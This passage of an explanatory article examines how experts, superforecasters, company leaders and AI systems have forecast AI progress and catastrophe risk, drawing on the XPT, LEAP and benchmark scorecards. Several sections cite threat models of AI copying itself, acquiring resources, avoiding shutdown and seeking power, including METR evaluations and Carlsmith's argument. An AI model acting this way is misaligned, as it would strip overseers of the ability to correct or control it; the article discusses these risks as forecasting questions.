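
| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

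The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of this gap is not evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. The exercise did test whether such people converge when they argue, and these participants hardly did. Even the fall from 25% to 20% was due less to the sceptics than it appears. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

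The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The participants were not engaging properly, or did not understand each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the long run.
- They had different views of the world in general, of which AI was only one case.

They found moderate evidence against the first explanation. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always say people should have engaged more deeply, but that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 or 100 had not. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, but misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation for a gap this large.

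### Both sides expected powerful AI

Most sceptics, like most of the concerned participants, thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The organisers defined it as AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

The sceptics put the chance that powerful AI will exist at 90% and the concerned group put it at 88%, so almost none of their disagreement about catastrophe is about whether the technology will arrive. If the catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's estimate of the risk by that chance gives the risk if such AI does exist. This is about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 0.90) and about 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 0.88).

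The calculation is approximate, because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median of individuals' conditional risks. Suppose three people put the chance of powerful AI at 50%, 90% and 99%, and the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 1% and 20%. Dividing the medians gives 10% ÷ 0.90, or 11%. But the three people's own conditional risks are 20%, 1% and 20%, with a median of 20%. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion here, because the two results being compared differ by a factor of about 170.

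The sceptics' low figure also depends on timing. If powerful AI appeared in 2095, it would have only five years to cause a catastrophe before the question closed in 2100. The organisers asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

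The typical sceptic expected machines to be better than people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but expected people to stay in charge for centuries after that. Some sceptics explained that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long list of awkward tasks would still need humans. These points might justify a delay of decades, but it is harder to see how they justify 350 years, and the institute itself lists this gap as unexplained. One possible explanation is that displacement on this scale requires far more than the 95% in the definition of powerful AI. The sceptics may also have used "2450" to mean "not for a very long time".

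### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups almost agreed when the question covered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of three harms: human extinction, a halving of the population because AI pursued the wrong goals, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

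The sceptics' 30% forecast covered a longer period than their 0.12% forecast of existential catastrophe before 2100, and it counted much milder outcomes. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took the 30% to mean that the sceptics also expect things to go badly, only later. Her reading accounts for the longer period but not for the milder outcomes. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times the 0.12%. They must have thought either that the danger would grow after 2100 or that most of the 30% was for something short of extinction or permanent collapse, but the medians don't show which.

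No one has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many participants in both groups said they had little confidence in their distant forecasts. Still, the groups' near-agreement shows that the sceptics weren't relying on a belief that AI is harmless. Several called their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.

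### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity very unlikely. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans drove many large mammals extinct on most continents, often without meaning to. Both patterns are real, and more facts about AI won't settle which one should be the base rate for very capable AI.

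The concerned participants were also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, published a well-known argument of this type in 2021, and some XPT participants borrowed its structure and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would become possible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives 13.5%. Two more steps, that the machines would disempower humanity completely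 and that this would be an existential catastrophe, lowered the probability to about 5%.

A participant in the XPT suspected that chains like this tend to produce answers around 5% whatever the truth is, because people give a step something near 50% when they can't picture it clearly. The worry is reasonable, and it also applies to people who give each step a low probability. Someone who gives 60% to each of six steps ends up with 4.7%, while someone who gives 30% to each ends up with 0.07%. A twofold difference at each step, which is an ordinary difference of opinion, becomes a 64-fold difference in the final answer. An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

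The organisers traced the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group to several separate questions, and it may have built up across them. These included how soon AI would far exceed human ability in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for such a system, and how well society would respond. Only some of these questions are about AI. Superforecasters have practised on questions like the last one, though never for a danger like this.

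Temperament may also matter. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experience, but nobody gave the participants a personality test. It is also unknown whether people who distrust long arguments make better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear connection between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

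### What would change their minds?

Much of the second study was a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. The organisers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn something.

Take someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. In the report's example, this person thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain reassuring event happens by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to fit together, because the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present one:

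0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of a person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, should equal their current estimate. Otherwise, they would already have a reason to change their estimate today. Someone who feels nearly certain of the answer to a question should therefore expect learning it to change their estimate very little, because the estimate already reflects the answer they expect.

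The Brier score is one way to measure how informative a crux is. Someone who honestly forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe expects a score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If they could learn the answer to the crux before forecasting, they would expect about 0.1787, which is 5% better. An oracle who told them whether the catastrophe would happen would bring the score to zero, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. That was good by the standards of this study. On the organisers' own measure, at least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle.

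A question can be very informative to one person without bringing two people's forecasts closer together. The best question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

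The concerned participants and the sceptics mostly differed on which questions would change their estimates of the risk. For the concerned group, the most important questions were mostly about whether researchers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. This group would also change its estimates a good deal if great powers went to war for at least a year, perhaps because a war would push governments to rush AI development. For the sceptics, the most important questions were whether lethal technologies would improve and whether anyone would catch an AI seeking power in a harmful way. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public debate, would do little to change either group's estimates.

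Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. This makes sense if the peers would change their minds only in response to new evidence, but it could also leave everyone waiting for others to change theirs first.

The search may have missed a better crux. In a separate project, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 more candidates. But the institute points out that it would be surprising if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, because the two sides would then probably have disagreed less to begin with.

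The question about METR remains open until 2030. In August 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by copying itself and escaping human control. That judgement is weak evidence about the final answer, because it covered one model and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The sceptics gave evaluators only about a 1% chance of finding such abilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if evaluators did find them, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's estimate would also rise, so the gap in percentage points could widen. The narrowing that the organisers calculated would come mainly from the concerned participants becoming less worried if nobody has found the abilities by 2030.

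## Who has been right about AI so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the XPT, found that experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate overall in their 2022 forecasts. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

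Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than the experts. Three of the questions were about how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models. A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

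| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models would improve at reasoning, so anyone who misjudged that would get all four wrong, and the experts' lead counts as evidence more like one good forecast than four.

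Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. Some of that accuracy may therefore come from general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of AI.

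Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two crude rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The political experts Tetlock studied had done worse than the same sort of rule twenty years earlier. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

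One XPT question for 2030 should further separate the groups' forecasting records. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

### Benchmark forecasts before ChatGPT

Forecasters had already underestimated AI on some of the same benchmarks. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

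Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with everyone else's. The Metaculus crowd, mostly self-selected amateurs, did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt. The XPT's AI experts came third, followed by its superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters.

AI researchers have sometimes predicted the pace of progress well. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened about six years later and judged the overall pace "just right". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task has since moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys one year apart. If researchers keep moving their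 dates closer, their earlier dates were probably too late.

### What the LEAP experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that it could score as events unfolded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts chosen as people officials would be likely to consult, including heavily cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second survey. The largest group of experts, 97 people, came from policy think tanks.

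LEAP avoids some of the XPT's weaknesses. It recruits people for their standing in AI or policy rather than for an interest in catastrophe, and it pays them partly for accuracy. Each survey takes the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster twice as long, whereas the XPT took four months.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
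| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026 |

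The programming result needs some caution because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump to 33% meant that the new model had solved five problems. Earlier models had solved three between them.

The third row uses METR's "time horizon", which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The best figure was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April 2026. Before it closed three weeks later, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel had not expected that much progress until around the end of the year.

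### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. People had solved one of them by 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids move. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

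The LEAP experts' forecast of a 60% chance of a solution by 2040 leaned towards what happened, but it implied only a small chance of one so soon. If they had thought the chance was the same each year until a solution came, 60% over fifteen years would mean about 6% in the first year. They probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make the first-year figure even lower. Their forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

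Machine-learning researchers' forecasts were much less accurate. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind. The figure appears in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores forecasts from the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for this, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill in someone who makes many public predictions.

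Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed that it might slow down again. He had also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. The odds of solving a problem are often a more accurate measure of progress. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. If the odds double at a steady rate, the score goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. Progress looks slow at first and then very fast, even though the odds double at the same rate throughout.

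FrontierMath followed this curve closely. The best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to about 40% a year later, doubling the odds five times. Nine more months at the same rate would have brought it to about 90%, and the actual score was 94%. The trend is much easier to see in hindsight, and when LEAP began in summer 2025, forecasters had only half a year of it to extrapolate from. Still, in January 2026, someone with no expertise in mathematics could have done this calculation and made a more accurate forecast than nearly every expert.

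### Superforecasters revise their views

In LEAP's first surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, the superforecasters usually expected slower progress. By the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, that difference had disappeared or reversed.

| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest software task an AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
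| Year when that length reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

AGI here meant a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists.

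The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at changing their minds in response to evidence, and their average rose the most, but it also started lower than the experts'.

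Anyone who dismisses superforecasters' views on AI because of the XPT is therefore relying on an old result. But LEAP's superforecasters may not be typical of superforecasters, because people who answer questions about AI every month will learn more about it than people who don't.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

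Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

### People who expected fast progress

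Forecasters who expected rapid change predicted benchmark results more accurately than most of the LEAP experts. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people about their predictions for 2025. Most came through its newsletter or posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the respondents' median answers.

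| End of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
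| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering, so respondents who knew about o3 had a much smaller increase to predict. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

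The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents had doubted that a model could do much to help a non-expert make such weapons, so even people who feared AI underestimated one of the more concrete dangers.

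*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then surpassing human ability altogether. Many readers thought its timeline absurdly fast. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described, so it was too fast but closer than nearly all the alternatives. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, but they thought delays more likely than speed-ups, so they would not have been surprised to find it somewhat fast.

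Kokotajlo had also written *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found that the technical forecasts in the 2021 piece mostly held up, including the prediction that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning and then become agents. The forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. The science-fiction writers whom Arb scored had shown the same weakness. Nardo thinks it will matter more from now on, because politics and economics increasingly determine how AI develops.

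### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have forecast some of the fastest progress. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the experts on the LEAP panel disagreed. On average, they expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this share as a probability.

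Two scorecards give company leaders very different marks. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they predicted for six months' time usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as wrong:

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
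- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks rather than a company head, expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021.

The fifth, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. The ledger covers only the most prominent predictions, and five are too few to support a percentage. It also counts a forecast as wrong if it comes true a few months late, while Todd measures the delay. Both methods are reasonable for different purposes. Amodei's missed deadline matters to a company deciding whether to hire programmers this year, while the shortness of the delay matters more to a government deciding whether to prepare for automated programming. Hinton's forecast can't be defended as slightly late, since hospitals still employ radiologists.

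### Todd's scorecard

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders came closest. He also scored his own forecasts. Of the rough milestones in his March 2025 article, he counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. In LEAP he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was well above most of the panel's forecasts but still far below the result.

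Todd also chose which forecasts to compare after seeing what had happened. His examples lean towards mathematics, coding and revenue, where AI has done especially well, and his main claim in 2025 was that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. A sceptic might have included household robots. However, most of his comparisons come from LEAP, whose questions the institute wrote beforehand, and the XPT and Steinhardt's benchmarks show errors in the same direction. The direction of the error therefore looks solid, but his ranking of the groups is less certain, because superforecasters and experts were close on many LEAP questions and company leaders rarely gave probabilities.

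Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This success matters because anyone who inferred economic upheaval from the benchmark scores would have been wrong. AI seems to be spreading through work a little faster than expected. Most of the panel thought it would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

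LEAP's experts expect the larger economic effects to take decades. In its tenth survey, in June and July 2026, the median expert predicted that advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* adds that the experts gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. Nobody can yet tell whether these forecasts are sensible or repeat the mistake the same people made about mathematics.

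### AI systems that forecast

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and the best are about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies, Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had scores too close to the superforecasters' to tell apart. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It also did better than the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often need more judgement than questions about share prices or temperatures.

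Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

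Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations cited market-based figures. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. In its main example, they gave 100% to a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. That improved their Brier score by less than 0.01, so the example is weak evidence that they forecast better than the market.

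Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. A score of zero means that the ten best bots, as a team, did as well as ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores for the bot team of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are small, and chance could easily explain the latest. But people still had the four highest individual scores that summer, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

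In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind a year later. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on the leaderboard of a Metaculus tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the leaderboard is public.

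Forecasters underestimated this kind of AI progress too. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions from prediction platforms at the time. Cassi's system closed that gap within five months, years earlier than most of the panel had expected. Many of the superforecasters had already warned that an early AI win on this benchmark would prove little, for much the same reasons that Good Judgment later gave.

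Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to test AI forecasters on less conventional questions. One kind is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Forecasts of what AI might do under different policies have the same form. Few markets exist for conditional questions, so a system that does well by finding the relevant market price will have fewer prices to use.

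## Does being right about AI progress make someone right about catastrophe?

The XPT's experts expected faster AI progress than its superforecasters did, and they were closer to what happened. They also put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Their better record on progress supports that higher estimate only if people who are more accurate about AI progress are also more accurate about catastrophe.

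### What the correlations can rule out

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A sample this small could easily miss a modest link between skill and worry. With 169 people, the 95% margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15, and for a group of 80 it is about 0.22. Luck in the scores makes a link even harder to detect. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, the observed correlation would be about half the true one, so a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. The result is evidence against a strong link, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

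Combining all 38 questions may also have hidden a link between accuracy about AI and estimates of its risk. People who expect technology to advance quickly did well on AI and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their total scores could look ordinary. A better test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk. The two would probably be positively correlated, because the experts were both more accurate about AI and more worried about it. But that result would depend on a few questions whose answers were correlated with each other.

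The scores did separate good forecasters from bad ones. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. In the institute's public survey, college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' 3%. The experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, so their agreement with a less accurate public does not make a high estimate a sign of poor forecasting.

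In ordinary forecasting tournaments, forecasters' past accuracy predicts their later accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological tests help identify good forecasters when little is known about their past performance, but past performance becomes the better guide as results accumulate. This holds when the later questions resemble the earlier ones. To find out how far this pattern extends, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of the XPT's forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the same people do well at all three dates, their views about 2100 will deserve more weight, though none of those questions will show who was right about extinction.

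### Four surprises or one?

Bayes' rule shows how much the AI results should change someone's mind. Each result multiplies the odds that the experts' view of AI progress is better than the superforecasters' by the ratio of the probability experts gave that result to the probability superforecasters gave it. These ratios are about 2.3 (MATH), 3.5 (MMLU), 2.2 (QuALITY) and 3.7 (the Olympiad gold medal).

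| How to count the results | Ratio in the experts' favour | Someone who began at 50% ends at | Someone who began at 20% ends at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four independent results | 65 | 98% | 94% |
| One result, using the largest ratio | 3.7 | 79% | 48% |
| One result, using the smallest ratio | 2.2 | 68% | 35% |

The figure of 65 is far too high because all four results depended on how quickly models got better at reasoning. Treating them as independent implies that the experts gave the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Hardly anyone in either group can have believed the odds were that low.

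A more realistic assumption is that the forecasters had two possible futures in mind, one in which language models soon become much better at reasoning and all four results are nearly certain, and one in which they don't and all four are nearly impossible. Suppose the experts gave the first future a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave it 10%, close to their average probabilities for the four results. Those would also be their probabilities of all four happening, a ratio of 2.5. Ten more benchmarks of the same kind would leave the ratio at 2.5, because the two groups disagreed only about how likely the first future was.

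The real figure is probably a little higher than 2.5, since an Olympiad medal requires written proofs and the other three tests do not, but it is much nearer to 2.5 than to 65. Someone who heavily trusted the superforecasters at first should now be unsure which group understood AI progress better, rather than certain that it was the experts.

### From speed to harm

Two people could both expect rapid progress and still disagree about whether advanced AI will be safe or kill everyone. They would have given the four results the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1. By Bayes' rule, no number of benchmark scores can then show which of them is right about the danger.

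Benchmark scores can still matter to someone whose estimate of the danger was low because they expected slow progress. The XPT's figures put a rough upper limit on how much that estimate should rise. Superforecasters gave the AI benchmark results an average probability of 9.7%, and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If they thought AI could cause extinction only with progress this fast, the results should raise their estimate to 0.38% ÷ 0.097, or about 3.9%. The same calculation raises the experts' estimate from 3% to about 12%, which would shrink the gap between the groups from eightfold to threefold. If a group thought the risk was the same whether progress was fast or slow, its estimate should not change.

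Some evidence suggests that the speed of AI progress matters a good deal to the risk of catastrophe. In LEAP's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Rapid progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to act, and it means more years of living with powerful AI before 2100. The sceptics' general approach may also have lost credibility. Many of them reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and this rule failed on AI benchmarks, though it has done better so far on jobs and economic growth.

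The reason to doubt that accuracy about AI progress carries over to catastrophe is that the two sides already agreed about the technology. The sceptics in the institute's second study thought powerful AI would very probably arrive by 2100 and very probably not destroy humanity, so its arrival would not prove them wrong. In the XPT too, most of the disagreement about catastrophe remained when participants assumed that AGI would exist by 2070.

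There is a stronger case against treating accuracy about AI progress as evidence of accuracy about harm. But people who agree about AI progress by 2100 can still disagree widely about progress by 2035, so sceptics who expected to have decades to prepare have a reason to raise their risk estimates. That reason comes from their own beliefs about what rapid progress would do, so they don't have to adopt the experts' figure.

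### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Since nobody can score these estimates against what happens in 2100, some researchers score them against other people's estimates. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the method that the XPT later used for its long-range questions:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
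2. Members discuss the question within their own team, then each predicts the other team's median forecast.
3. The organisers calculate both medians.
4. They pay each person according to the squared gap between that person's prediction and the other team's median, with more money for a smaller gap.

The hope is that a forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth will predict its answer best by looking for the truth too.

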